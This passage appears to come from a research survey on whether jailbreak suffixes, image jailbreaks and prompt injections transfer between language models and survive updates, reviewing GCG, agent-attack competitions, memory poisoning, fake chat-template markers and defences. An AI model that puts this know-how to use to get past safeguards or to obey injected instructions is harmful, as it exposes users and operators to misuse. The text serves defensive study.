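| Preference-trained models from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling families | One | Six |
| Test requests | 388 new requests | 25 requests used in the search, from a more varied set |
| Judge | Check for refusal phrases | Llama Guard, a classifier |
| Main figure | Best suffix, or success with any suffix | Average gain from three suffixes |

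The choice of target models probably matters most to how much transfer a study finds. The 13-model study used the same requests, judge and method of averaging for every model, yet some models showed clear gains and others showed none, so the differences must come mainly from the models. A study that tests more of the resistant models will find less transfer.

The measured gains depend partly on how replies are judged. A reply can avoid every refusal phrase without being harmful, and Tan and colleagues found that a phrase check gave much higher success rates than GPT-4o for the same GCG attacks. Llama Guard would not count some of the replies that a phrase check counts as successful attacks. Meade and colleagues judged only the first 64 tokens of each reply, so they could have missed harmful content that appeared later.

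Averaging across suffixes also lowers the figures. If one suffix works on 60% of requests and two others fail completely, the best result is 60% and the average is 20%. The best result matters to an attacker who can try all three and keep one, but the average is a better estimate of what a single search will produce.

The difference in test requests is harder to interpret. On four models trained with example replies, the suffixes did better on new requests from the same set than on the requests used to make them. This is the reverse of the expected pattern, which would have favoured the later study. The original collection also contained many similar requests, including 25 with the word "bomb", so a suffix could score well by working on a common type of request.

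In GPT-4's case, another possible reason is that OpenAI changed the model or added filters before the later test, since Zou and colleagues had shared their results with the company before publishing. Meade and colleagues therefore gave more weight to open models, whose parameters and settings they could check.

Together, the studies indicate that some suffixes transfer to some models, and a few transfer well, but one cannot expect a given suffix to work on most other models. Meade and colleagues found that GCG did not reliably produce suffixes that transfer to preference-trained models, but they do not rule out that such suffixes exist.

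Transfer was also modest in *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025), where GCG suffixes succeeded on 15.5% of requests to GPT-3.5, 17.0% to GPT-4 and 7.5% to Phi-2, a small Microsoft model. The paper calls this substantial because GCG had succeeded on only 9% of requests to Llama 2, and it suggests that the models share basic weaknesses.

That conclusion depends on how often the target models would have answered without a suffix. GPT-4 answered 8% of requests without one in the 2023 experiment, and a similar rate here would account for nearly half of the 17%. The comparison also included TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt in readable language. TAP's prompts transferred 7.5% to 9.5% of the time, so readable text had no advantage on the two OpenAI models.

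### Images that work on one model

Some language models accept images as well as text, and an attacker can search for an image that makes such a model answer harmful requests. This is easier than searching for a string in one respect, because a program can adjust each pixel's colour slightly instead of replacing whole tokens. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested whether these images transfer among more than 40 open models.

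Researchers made jailbreak images for 30 models, one model at a time. Every image worked on the model it was made for, across many different requests, but hardly any worked on other models. Transfer was no better when the two models shared the component that processes images or the language model that writes the reply. It failed even to models whose language component had no safety training, so strong refusal training can't be the reason.

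They then searched for images that would work on eight models at once. Finding these took about as many steps as finding images for a single model. The images worked on all eight models but failed on every model outside the group. In this experiment, success on several models was not evidence that an image would work on another.

The researchers tested how similar two models had to be for an image to transfer by comparing models that started from the same components and differed in one detail of later training. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, scored how harmful and useful the replies were. An image made on one model scored about 87.5% on that model. On three models trained with additional data, the same image raised the score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. An image also transferred partially to later versions of its source model, but less so as training continued.

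A difference in training procedure prevented transfer altogether between two versions of a model that began with identical parts. In the first version, developers trained the part that connects the image component to the language model, and only then trained the language model. In the second, they trained the connecting part and the language model together from the start. An image made for the second version did not work on the first.

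When Schaeffer and colleagues made images using eight close relatives of a target model, the images worked on most targets nearly as well as a direct attack. The images still failed on the model whose first stage of training was separate. Few outside attackers would have eight such relatives of a commercial model.

These experiments show that an attack can be highly universal, working on nearly any request to one model, and still have almost no effect on another. They do not show that images can never transfer. The researchers say that a different search might have done better, and they suggest that an image may have so many adjustable pixels that a search can too easily find a solution specific to the source model. The experiments also do not establish how often text will transfer.

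### Attacks written by people

For more recent commercial models, the largest tests of transfer come from public competitions. Participants attack AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email or a web browser. Many of the attacks are prompt injections, which are attempts to make an agent follow instructions that its user or operator would not want. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides those instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. This differs from a jailbreak because the agent may fail by following the wrong person's instructions, even if the action is one it would normally perform.

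*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, with the UK AI Security Institute. In March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attacks on 22 models, and more than 60,000 succeeded. The organizers then tried successful attacks on other models.

Attacks that worked on more resistant models were more likely to work on other models. Models from the same developer tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks, and less resistant models were vulnerable to attacks from many sources. One template, with only the harmful task changed, succeeded on 58% of the test behaviours on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. Those models came from different companies, so readable attacks can transfer between models from different developers.

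*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent perform a harmful action without revealing it in its final reply. Success ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

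The researchers selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them on the 13 models and two others. Four models that could not process images received a slightly smaller set. The success rate was 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. These rates are much higher than those in the competition because every attack in the set had already worked at least once.

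These figures also include attacks that had originally succeeded on the target itself, which matters most for the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5. About 67 of the 2,679 attacks succeeded against it. The set included 44 attacks that had worked on it before, and at least half of those worked again. So at most about 45 of the successes came from other models' attacks, a transfer rate of no more than about 1.7%.

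Transfer in the other direction was far higher. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. Of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, none worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25% to 64% worked on the more vulnerable models.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks strong enough to overcome good safety training exploit more fundamental weaknesses. But even if all the attacks exploit the same weakness, selection could explain why those collected from a resistant model work more often on other models. A resistant model filters out weak attacks that would succeed on a vulnerable one.

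Other features of the competition may have raised the transfer rates. Participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, so some attacks had in effect been developed on several models. A few skilled people also contributed a large share of the successes. But many attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the original model, so some attacks that seemed not to transfer may have failed by chance on a single try.

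Some of the attacks contained odd formatting like that in public jailbreaks. In the 2025 competition, one strategy that had some success on every model included typed imitations of chat-template markers. In the later competition, attacks with fake syntax and dividers were among the three types that transferred best, at around 30%. This fits the idea that models can mistake a user's text for structure. But attacks used about four strategies on average, so the 30% figure does not isolate the effect of the formatting.

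*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, lists further rounds of the prompt-injection competition up to August 2026. Participants in these rounds look for attacks against current models, so the success rates measure how often people can break a model. They would measure transfer only if the organizers also ran each attack on other models.

### Automatic attacks on recent models

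Automatic searches can also produce readable jailbreaks. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) took 40 simulated conversations that had produced the most harmful replies from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, and replayed them unchanged on commercial models. Seven of the 40 produced seriously harmful replies from Claude Opus 4.7, but only three of those replies received the highest harm score. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the counts were six and two. The conversations worked much more often on GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

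These rates apply to the 40 most successful conversations, so a typical conversation from the search would probably do worse. With so few attacks, the difference between seven and six isn't meaningful. Even so, some readable jailbreaks made on an open model worked without changes on commercial models released in 2026.

Whether an attack transfers can depend as much on the software around a model as on the model itself. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) tested attacks that plant harmful instructions in an agent's memory for later use. The researchers tuned the attacks on GPT-5-mini and then tried them on GPT-5. With a memory system that searches stored text for relevant passages, the success rate fell only from 80% to 70%. With another system, Mem0, it fell from 85% to 0%. The study suggests that Mem0 needs more precisely formatted attacks, which would have to be tuned again for GPT-5.

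None of these results involves unreadable suffixes. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) reports the closest recent test. It adapts GCG to indirect prompt injection, placing unreadable tokens before and after a readable instruction. It tests these strings in simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, and counts an attack as successful only if the agent carries out the attacker's action, such as sending an email, so a judge can't mistake an agreeing reply for a successful attack.

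On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, GCG succeeded 24.1% of the time and TAP 45.2%. Attacks designed to work on many tasks also worked on new tasks, including tasks in other domains. But attacks made on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. TAP still succeeded about 5% of the time when the researchers ran it directly against GPT-5.

The result is consistent with the 13-model study, in which strings could work on many requests to one model and fail on other models. But it is limited evidence about jailbreak suffixes on large commercial models, because the source models were small, GCG was only moderately successful on them, and the agent had to ignore a planted instruction rather than refuse a harmful request.

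There seems to be no published test of transferred jailbreak suffixes on the newest commercial models. The high rates from 2023 are for models that are now several generations old, and the recent competition results are mostly for readable attacks on agents. Neither shows how often a GCG suffix made on an open model today would work on a current commercial one. The closest evidence, from GPT-5, suggests that it would rarely work.

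## Do the strings still work on the next version of a model?

A string can also stop working on the model it was made for, because developers keep updating their models. They can train a new model from scratch, which produces new weights (parameters). They can keep the same base model and give it different safety training. Or they can leave the model unchanged and add filters, which are separate programs that check the prompt, the reply or both.

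New weights are likely to weaken an adversarial suffix more than other jailbreaks. GCG fits a suffix to one set of parameters, and a new model may also have a new tokenizer, so using the old suffix is much like trying it on another company's model. A public jailbreak written in ordinary sentences is likely to be affected less, because the new model can still interpret its instructions.

New safety training on the same base model usually leaves the tokenizer unchanged. The developer might include the string in the training examples so that the model learns to refuse it. The training might also strengthen refusal in general, so that the string no longer makes the model likely enough to begin its reply by agreeing.

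A filter rejects the prompt or stops the reply, but it doesn't change how the string affects the model. The string would still work if someone could send it to the model without the filter.

### Why outsiders can't tell which change did it

All three cases look much the same to a user, because a prompt that used to get an answer no longer does. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows how hard it is to identify the cause. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual filters, using difficult jailbreaks spread over several messages, and the model resisted them about as well as its recent predecessors. But OpenAI had also added classifiers that read Sol's activations while it writes. If they detect signs of harmful content in certain sensitive subjects, the system pauses the reply while a second check decides whether to block it.

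Suppose an old jailbreak worked on GPT-5.5 but failed on GPT-5.6 Sol. The model alone was no harder to jailbreak overall, but the new filters could have blocked the prompt, or the new weights could have stopped that particular prompt from working. OpenAI can find out which by testing the prompt with the filters off, but its users can't.

You also can't tell from a model's name whether a string will still work, because different versions can share a name. In August 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT users an updated GPT-5.6 Sol, while its coding tool, Codex, kept the July version. Both had the same set of safeguards, but someone who tried a string in both products would have been testing two different models.

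Researchers can look for indirect clues about why a string stopped working. If the new version also refuses more of the harmful requests that come without a jailbreak, broader safety training is a plausible cause. If it answers those requests as before, something may be reacting to the jailbreak text itself. The early studies of ChatGPT contain an example of each.

### The record from 2023 and early 2024

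Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They asked sensitive questions first without a jailbreak and then inside one fixed public jailbreak, the prompt with the most votes in a large online collection. With the jailbreak, GPT-4 directly answered 78.0% of the questions in March and 31.0% in June.

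The prompt stayed the same, so the attackers' skill can't explain the fall. However, GPT-4 also answered fewer of the plain questions in June, so it may have become more cautious in general, without any special defence against this prompt. The jailbreak still got an answer to nearly a third of the questions in June. The figures cover one jailbreak, and they count answers without measuring how useful they were.

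Shen and colleagues tested many more prompts on GPT-3.5 and found a different pattern. Jailbreaks from the larger communities worked about equally well on the March and June versions but far less well on the November version. The success rate for questions without a jailbreak stayed roughly the same throughout, which fits the researchers' suspicion that OpenAI had added a safeguard against known jailbreaks. Three prompts from smaller communities still worked more than 80% of the time, perhaps because OpenAI hadn't come across them.

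The size of the decline depends on which prompts a study tests. *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) tested hand-written jailbreaks on the same three versions and reported success rates of 77.2%, 66.1% and 51.3%. The fall between June and November was much smaller than the one Shen and colleagues found. The two studies used different prompts, questions and judges, so neither result can be used as a general lifespan for public jailbreaks. In the 2024 study, prompts newly made for each version stayed above 80%, so the decline of old jailbreaks did not mean that new ones had become hard to make.

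*Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) compared successive versions of the best-known public jailbreak. Older versions succeeded less often, while the newest worked in all 200 attempts. The study attributes this to OpenAI having recognized the older patterns and begun to ban them, but the older versions may have been weaker from the start. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing how well each version worked when it was new.

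*JailbreakRadar* (2024) describes tests of a set of attacks every two weeks. On GPT-3.5, every attack except PAIR began to work less well on 16 February, around the time OpenAI moved the service to a newer version. Unlike a fixed prompt, PAIR can adapt to an update because it keeps rewriting its requests. Results on GPT-4 were steadier, perhaps simply because OpenAI hadn't replaced the model. At the time of the study, the name "GPT-4" still pointed to a version from June 2023.

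The study also notes that developers often improve safety without publishing release notes. Small changes continued on GPT-3.5 after the February update, possibly because OpenAI was still adjusting it, though chance differences between replies could also produce them.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) tracked the popularity of public jailbreaks through votes for 76 prompts in 188 archived copies of the Jailbreak Chat website, saved between February and December 2023. Different prompts dominated at different times. The study used the votes to simulate which jailbreaks people would choose, assuming that beginners would find the prompts with the most votes. But a prompt keeps its old votes after the model is updated, so it can still have a high total when it no longer works.

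### A suffix after fine-tuning

These studies follow human-written prompts or attacks that need no access to a model's parameters. None follows a GCG suffix from one model version to the next. In the closest test, Du, Fang and colleagues (*TrapSuffix*, 2026) made suffixes on three open-weight models and tried them on the same models after defensive fine-tuning.

The fine-tuning freezes a model's existing parameters and trains a small set of additional numbers so that certain rare "trap" tokens attract a suffix search. The search then either fails or leaves recognizable tokens in the suffix it finds. Before this training, a search method designed to produce transferable suffixes succeeded on 89% of requests to Qwen2.5-7B, 81% to Vicuna-13B and 38% to Llama-3-8B. When the researchers tried suffixes from the original models on the adapted versions, none worked on any of the three.

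That zero depends on an unusual definition of success. Du and colleagues do not count a harmful answer as a successful attack if the suffix contains trap tokens, because a defender could trace it. This made a large difference when they attacked the adapted models directly. They recorded 124 harmful answers but could trace 109 of them, which left only 15 to count as successes. With five attacks on three models and 100 requests each, the rates are

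harmful answers: 124 ÷ 1,500 ≈ 8%

harmful answers without a trace: 15 ÷ 1,500 = 1%

The average without the defence was 53%, so 8% is still a large improvement. The rule probably doesn't explain the zero for the older suffixes, because suffixes made on the original models generally weren't traceable.

More seriously, the training and the main tests drew on the same set of 100 harmful requests, so the adapted models may have learned to resist attacks on those requests in particular. The zero is therefore good evidence that targeted training can disable old suffixes, but weaker evidence about how well it would work on new requests.

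Most fine-tuning has nothing to do with suffixes. A company might, for example, train a model to answer questions about its products. One could test whether such training breaks old suffixes by training a copy of the model on ordinary instructions alone and comparing it with the defended version. Du and colleagues' method combines ordinary instruction examples with four special training goals, and they ran a less direct test by removing one or two of these goals at a time. New GCG searches against the resulting models succeeded on none of 25 requests, compared with 16% on the original model.

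This result is weak evidence about ordinary fine-tuning. At least two of the special goals remained in every version, and the 16% was only four of 25 requests. The researchers also made new suffixes for this test instead of trying old ones.

Another of their results suggests that changing a model's parameters isn't enough to disable a suffix. Suffixes made on Llama-3-8B failed on its adapted version but worked on 20% of requests to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11% to GPT-4.1 mini, even though both models' parameters differ from Llama's far more than the adapted version's do. So the content of the defensive training probably mattered, although some of the requests to the commercial models might have succeeded without a suffix.

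The image attacks that Schaeffer and colleagues studied also partly survived further training of the same model, but faded as the training continued. Text suffixes might behave similarly, though images are a different kind of input. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusal, as it did when Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on a few harmful examples, and an old suffix would then have less to overcome. Ordinary fine-tuning would probably weaken some suffixes and leave others working, but none of these studies tested this directly.

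### Blocking a string or a type of attack

A developer who discovers a working jailbreak can block its exact text, but a small edit may get around the block. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a few examples are enough to block a whole type of attack.

The researchers used six types of jailbreak, including encoded requests, long series of invented examples, and conversations that move gradually towards a forbidden subject. Each defence received one successful example of each type. A language model wrote about 1,000 imitations per type, applying the same approach to other harmful requests. The researchers used these imitations to build five defences around GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

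Each defence was tested on new attacks of the same type, and then on variants it had not seen. For example, the original encoded requests used a Caesar cipher or numerical codes for characters, while the variant used Morse code. A defence that had learned to recognize only the original encodings would miss requests in Morse code.

One defence used regular expressions, which are rules for matching patterns of characters. Another retrained a classifier that checks each prompt before the model answers. Given one example of each type of jailbreak, both reduced jailbreak success on the same types by a factor of more than 15. The regular expressions did considerably worse on the variants because they were tied more closely to the form of the examples. The classifier reduced success by 99.6% on the same types and 93.6% on the variants, with little increase in refusals of ordinary requests.

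Generating more imitations helped the classifier a great deal. But the researchers chose the variants in advance, and an attacker who could keep testing the updated filter might find better ones. The method also requires the developer to notice a successful jailbreak, even if only after the reply has gone out.

None of the six types was an optimized suffix. A language model can imitate the idea behind a role-play prompt by changing the story, but a GCG suffix has no obvious idea to imitate. A classifier might still learn to recognize unreadable text in general, and one patch could then cover many suffixes. The experiment doesn't show how likely that is.

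Developers now describe responding to individual jailbreaks in a similar way. OpenAI says it reproduces reported jailbreaks, tries to fix the weaknesses and tests again. Before releasing GPT-5.6, it also used more than 700,000 hours of computing on AI chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The British government's AI Security Institute sends its findings to developers, who try to fix the problems and report back.

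A test from July 2026 suggests that some companies' defences now cover many known types of attack. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an announcement from a nonprofit AI security group, describes testing each of four models with 1,500 attacks built by combining more than 60 publicly documented techniques. FAR.AI counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as biology or cybersecurity.

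| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

Many of the combinations were probably new to the developers, so a list of known strings probably wouldn't stop them all. The two models without universal jailbreaks seem to have broader protection, at least against this set of techniques. But the test compares models from different companies at a single point in time, so it doesn't show whether their protection came from rapid patching, better safety training or something else.

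### The cost of a new jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get answers to requests about biological misuse from the first system and more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, from the second.

A UK government announcement describes this as a change "between model generations". The institute doesn't name the systems, and they may not be successive versions from the same developer. Two systems also aren't enough to establish a general trend. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's team of attackers, gave a similar gap between subjects, with about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

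*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article republished by The Indian Express (2026), reports that Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. This is the figure available for 2026, but it can't simply extend the earlier comparison because it concerns hacking instead of biology and may involve a different developer.

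These times measure how much work it takes to find an attack, not how likely an old string is to still work. If an update broke every known jailbreak but an expert could write a new one in 10 minutes, the system would still be easy to attack. A long search gives somewhat better evidence about old attacks, since an expert would normally try the public ones first. In the institute's comparison, a publicly known weakness was enough to break the first system, while the second required a new jailbreak. This suggests that the known attacks the expert tried on the second system failed, but it doesn't show whether they had ever worked on an earlier version.

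A newer or more capable model isn't necessarily harder to jailbreak. The institute found almost no relationship between models' scores on a difficult science test and how well they resisted attacks in a public competition targeting AI agents (R² = 0.097, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one). It attributes the differences in resistance mainly to how much work developers put into their safeguards.

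Open-weight models are an exception to much of this, because a developer can release a safer version but can't update copies that people have already downloaded. A suffix that works on a saved copy of Llama 2 will keep working on that copy as long as someone runs it with the same settings.

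## Why do strings transfer between models at all?

Suffixes made on Llama-3-8B failed on a retrained copy of that model, but some of them worked on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which has different parameters and a different developer. Whether two models are related is therefore a poor guide to whether a string will transfer between them. Researchers had encountered the same puzzle in image-recognition programs ten years before GCG.

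### Pictures that fool several classifiers

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make an image classifier mislabel it. They found one for every picture they tried, and it was usually too slight for a person to notice. In one set of examples, a network labelled every altered picture an ostrich.

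To test whether such a change exploits an accident in one network's training, the researchers split 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits into two halves and trained three networks. Networks A and B learned from the same half but differed in size. Network C was the same size as A but learned from the other half. The researchers altered a separate set of test pictures until a network got all of them wrong, then showed those pictures to the other two.

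| Pictures altered to fool | Errors by A | Errors by B | Errors by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Network B | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Network C | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| No network (random noise of similar size) | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |

The altered pictures caused two to ten times as many errors in the other networks as random noise did, so the transfer wasn't purely accidental, but most of the pictures didn't transfer. Pictures altered for A fooled B four times as often as pictures altered for B fooled A, although both networks had learned from the same examples.

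*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes adversarial examples to the linearity of neural networks. A linear calculation multiplies each pixel's value by a weight and adds up the results, so many tiny changes can have a large combined effect. With 1,000 pixels and weights of 1 or −1, changing each pixel by 0.01 in the right direction changes the total by 10. If networks of different designs learn similar weights for the same task, the same pixel changes will shift the totals in all of them.

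### Cues that people don't notice

A later explanation puts the cause in the pictures. According to Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, classifiers learn cues that really do predict the right answer but that a tiny change can reverse. Suppose a classifier has to tell dogs (y = 1) from cats (y = −1), and f is the strength of some cue in a picture. Then

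usefulness = average of y × f

Suppose a faint texture scores 0.5 on dogs and −0.5 on cats, so its usefulness is 0.5. If an invisible change to the image can move the score by 0.8, a dog can score −0.3 and a cat 0.3, and the texture then indicates the wrong animal. Ear shape might be just as useful, but if an invisible change can move its score by only 0.1, it still indicates the right one. Ilyas and colleagues call cues like the texture non-robust features. Ordinary training rewards only correct answers, so it doesn't steer a classifier away from these features.

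To show that such cues exist, the researchers made a training set in which every label looked wrong. For example, they might invisibly change every picture of a dog so that an existing classifier called it a cat, then label it "cat". They treated every other kind of picture the same way, giving each kind its own fixed wrong label. Then they trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary ones with the correct labels.

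If the new network had learned from what people can see in the pictures, it would have called ordinary dogs cats and scored close to zero. Instead, it got 43.7% right on a standard collection with ten categories, where guessing would get 10%, and 64.4% on a second collection. Only the invisible changes linked the pictures to their labels in a way that also held for ordinary pictures, so those changes must have contained real cues.

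This could explain transfer. The cues belong to the pictures, so networks trained separately are likely to learn many of the same ones, and a change that reverses a shared cue will fool every network that learned it. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five designs of network on a mislabelled set made with one original network. The designs that learned most from the set were also fooled most often by pictures altered to fool the original network. Five designs is a small sample, but the results could easily have contradicted the explanation.

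The theory doesn't cover every altered picture. Preetum Nakkiran constructed changes that do not transfer, and a new network could not learn a good classifier from them, so some changes exploit the quirks of a single network. The cues may also be less strange than they look, since *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that the fragile cues rely on the same underlying patterns as the robust ones.

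### From pictures to text

Text also contains regularities that people don't notice, and this is the part of the theory that applies to text most easily. In web text, for example, a lone space token usually comes before a number. Any model trained on enough web text could learn this, so a string that exploited it might affect several models.

The comparison is weaker for refusal. The classifiers in these experiments had the same task and learned from similar pictures, and whether a picture shows a dog is a fact about the picture. A refusal follows a policy that each developer teaches in its own way, so two models could learn the same regularity from web text and still differ in how it affects their refusals.

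The classifier results don't automatically extend to chat models, even for images. Schaeffer and colleagues' jailbreak images almost never worked on a second model, so whatever makes altered pictures fool several classifiers was not enough to make these images transfer.

### Vicuna and ChatGPT

"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models," which introduced GCG, suggests a more specific cause. Vicuna, the source of most of the paper's suffixes, was trained to converse on data that its developers collected from ChatGPT, which makes it something like a distilled copy of GPT-3.5. Attacks on image classifiers often transfer much better between a model and its distilled copy than between independent models. According to the paper, it is therefore unsurprising that Vicuna's suffixes worked on GPT-3.5. The paper adds that GPT-4 and Claude 2, where success rates were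 lower, might resist the suffixes because they are less closely related to Vicuna, and not because their safety training is better.

Their evidence for this is weak. They compared suffixes made on several source models, averaging the success rates over a group of commercial models. The best source was a set of Llama models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs. But if distillation was the reason, the advantage should appear mainly on Claude, and the average can't show whether it did. They proposed a better test, which was to make distilled versions of Claude, GPT-4 and other models and see whether attacks on each original model improved.

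The transfer rates from 2023 give the hypothesis mixed support. If it is right, Vicuna suffixes should work better on GPT-3.5, Vicuna's close relative, than on GPT-4. The better Vicuna suffix did no better on GPT-3.5 than on GPT-4, but GPT-3.5 was more vulnerable when success with any of the four suffixes counted. Meade and colleagues later found transfer to GPT-3.5 but little to GPT-4, which also fits the hypothesis.

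A distilled model also may not always share its teacher's weaknesses. GCG broke Meade and colleagues' distilled copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat far more easily than the original, so a suffix optimized on such a copy might be too weak to work on its teacher.

### Do similar models share jailbreaks?

Two models can be similar even if neither was copied from the other. Angell and colleagues tested whether more similar models are also vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. They used 20 open models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Each model can be the source of a jailbreak for any of the other 19, which gives 380 pairs. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and ran each of the resulting 10,329 prompts ten times on every model.

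Comparing the models' activations directly would not work, because models differ in how many numbers they use and what each number represents. The researchers instead checked whether two models agree about which prompts are alike. They gave every model 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded its activations at the last token, four fifths of the way through its layers. For each instruction, they listed the 100 others with the closest activations, its nearest neighbours. Then they calculated

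similarity = (neighbours on both models' lists) ÷ (neighbours on at least one model's list)

counting over all the instructions together.

Suppose the only instruction compared is a request for a bread recipe, and each list has three neighbours. One model's list is {b, c, d} and the other's is {b, c, e}. The lists share two of the four distinct neighbours, so the similarity is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. Real pairs of models rarely scored above 0.5. The instructions were all harmless, so refusals didn't directly affect the measure.

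The researchers measured transfer by how well a jailbreak's strength on the source predicted its success on the target. Strength is again the average score of ten replies, and a prompt succeeded if the best of the target's ten replies scored 0.5 or more. The transfer score (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed, with ties counting as half.

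Suppose two prompts that succeeded on the target had strengths of 0.9 and 0.5 on the source, while two that failed had strengths of 0.6 and 0.1. The success is stronger in three of the four possible success-failure pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A score of 0.5 would mean that strength on the source did not help predict success on the target.

No highly similar pair of models had a low transfer score. But some pairs with low similarity had high scores, so models don't have to be alike in this sense to share jailbreaks. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

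There are three reasons to be cautious about this result. The AUROC depends on how the prompts are ranked, not on how many work, so it can be high even for a target that resists nearly all of them, if the few that succeed were strong on the source. The researchers also measured activations at the depth that best predicted transfer, which probably inflates the result. Finally, models from one family are likely to have similar safety training as well as similar activations, so it is hard to tell which matters.

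### Making two models more alike

A correlation can't show that similarity causes transfer, so Angell and colleagues changed how similar some of the models were. In three experiments, they trained one model only on replies that a model from another family had given to harmless instructions. Similarity rose each time, in one case from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that were strong on the retrained model worked better on the model it had imitated than jailbreaks that were strong on the model before retraining. GCG suffixes made on the retrained models also transferred better.

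This is the best evidence that resemblance causes transfer, because the researchers changed only the source model. It is also the kind of test that the distillation hypothesis needed, though on different models. Training one model on another's ordinary replies can evidently make it more useful for finding the other's weaknesses, even if the training data includes no responses to harmful requests.

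It is less clear whether the rise in measured similarity affected transfer. The retrained model also picked up the other model's wording and style, which could affect transfer on their own. Transfer did not closely track measured similarity during training. Angell and colleagues think this is because they measured similarity at one layer, while a reply depends on the whole model. When they tried the same training with models from the same family, similarity hardly changed, perhaps because those models had already learned from the same data or from each other.

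They conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, not merely a failure of safety training to cover unusual input. Both explanations could be true given the results, since two models could represent a strange prompt in the same way and both lack the training to refuse it.

### How far a suffix pushes

Similarity between models also doesn't explain what a suffix has to do inside the target model to work. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for the answer in the refusal direction. They used GCG to make 10,000 suffixes on each of four models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests, and tried every suffix on the other 99 requests to the same model, which gave 990,000 combinations per model. These tests of universality make up most of the study, and a smaller part tests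 transfer to another model.

Their main measure, suffix push, is the fall in a request's projection on the refusal direction when someone adds the suffix. In the earlier example with two-number activations, the projection was 5 without the suffix and 1 with it, so

suffix push = 5 − 1 = 4

The suffix moved the activation from (5, 2.5) to (3, −1), mostly along the refusal direction. The part of the movement at right angles to that direction, which Ball and colleagues call the orthogonal shift, had a length of 0.5. They also recorded the starting projection, here 5, because a request that begins further along the refusal direction might be harder to jailbreak.

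They combined the three measures in a logistic regression, which estimates the probability p that a suffix works:

log[p ÷ (1 − p)] = constant + a × starting projection + b × suffix push + c × orthogonal shift + other terms

The other terms allow for interactions between the measures, unusually easy requests and unusually strong suffixes. The researchers put all three measures on a common scale, so the sizes of a, b and c are comparable. On Qwen, b was 3.05, so raising the push by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by about 21 (e to the power 3.05) if the other two measures are average. This would raise a combination's chance of success from 1% to about 18%.

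| Suffixes made on → tried on | Starting projection (a) | Suffix push (b) | Orthogonal shift (c) | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B → same model | −1.29 | 3.05 | 0.29 | 69% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat → same model | −1.38 | 3.61 | −0.28 | 59% |
| Vicuna-13B → same model | −4.85 | 3.45 | −0.78 | 50% |
| Llama-3.2-1B → same model | not significant | 1.06 | 0.53 | 19% |
| Llama-3.2-1B → Qwen2.5-3B | −1.26 | 1.34 | 0.53 | 35% |
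| Qwen2.5-3B → Llama-3.2-1B | not significant | not significant | not significant | 4% |

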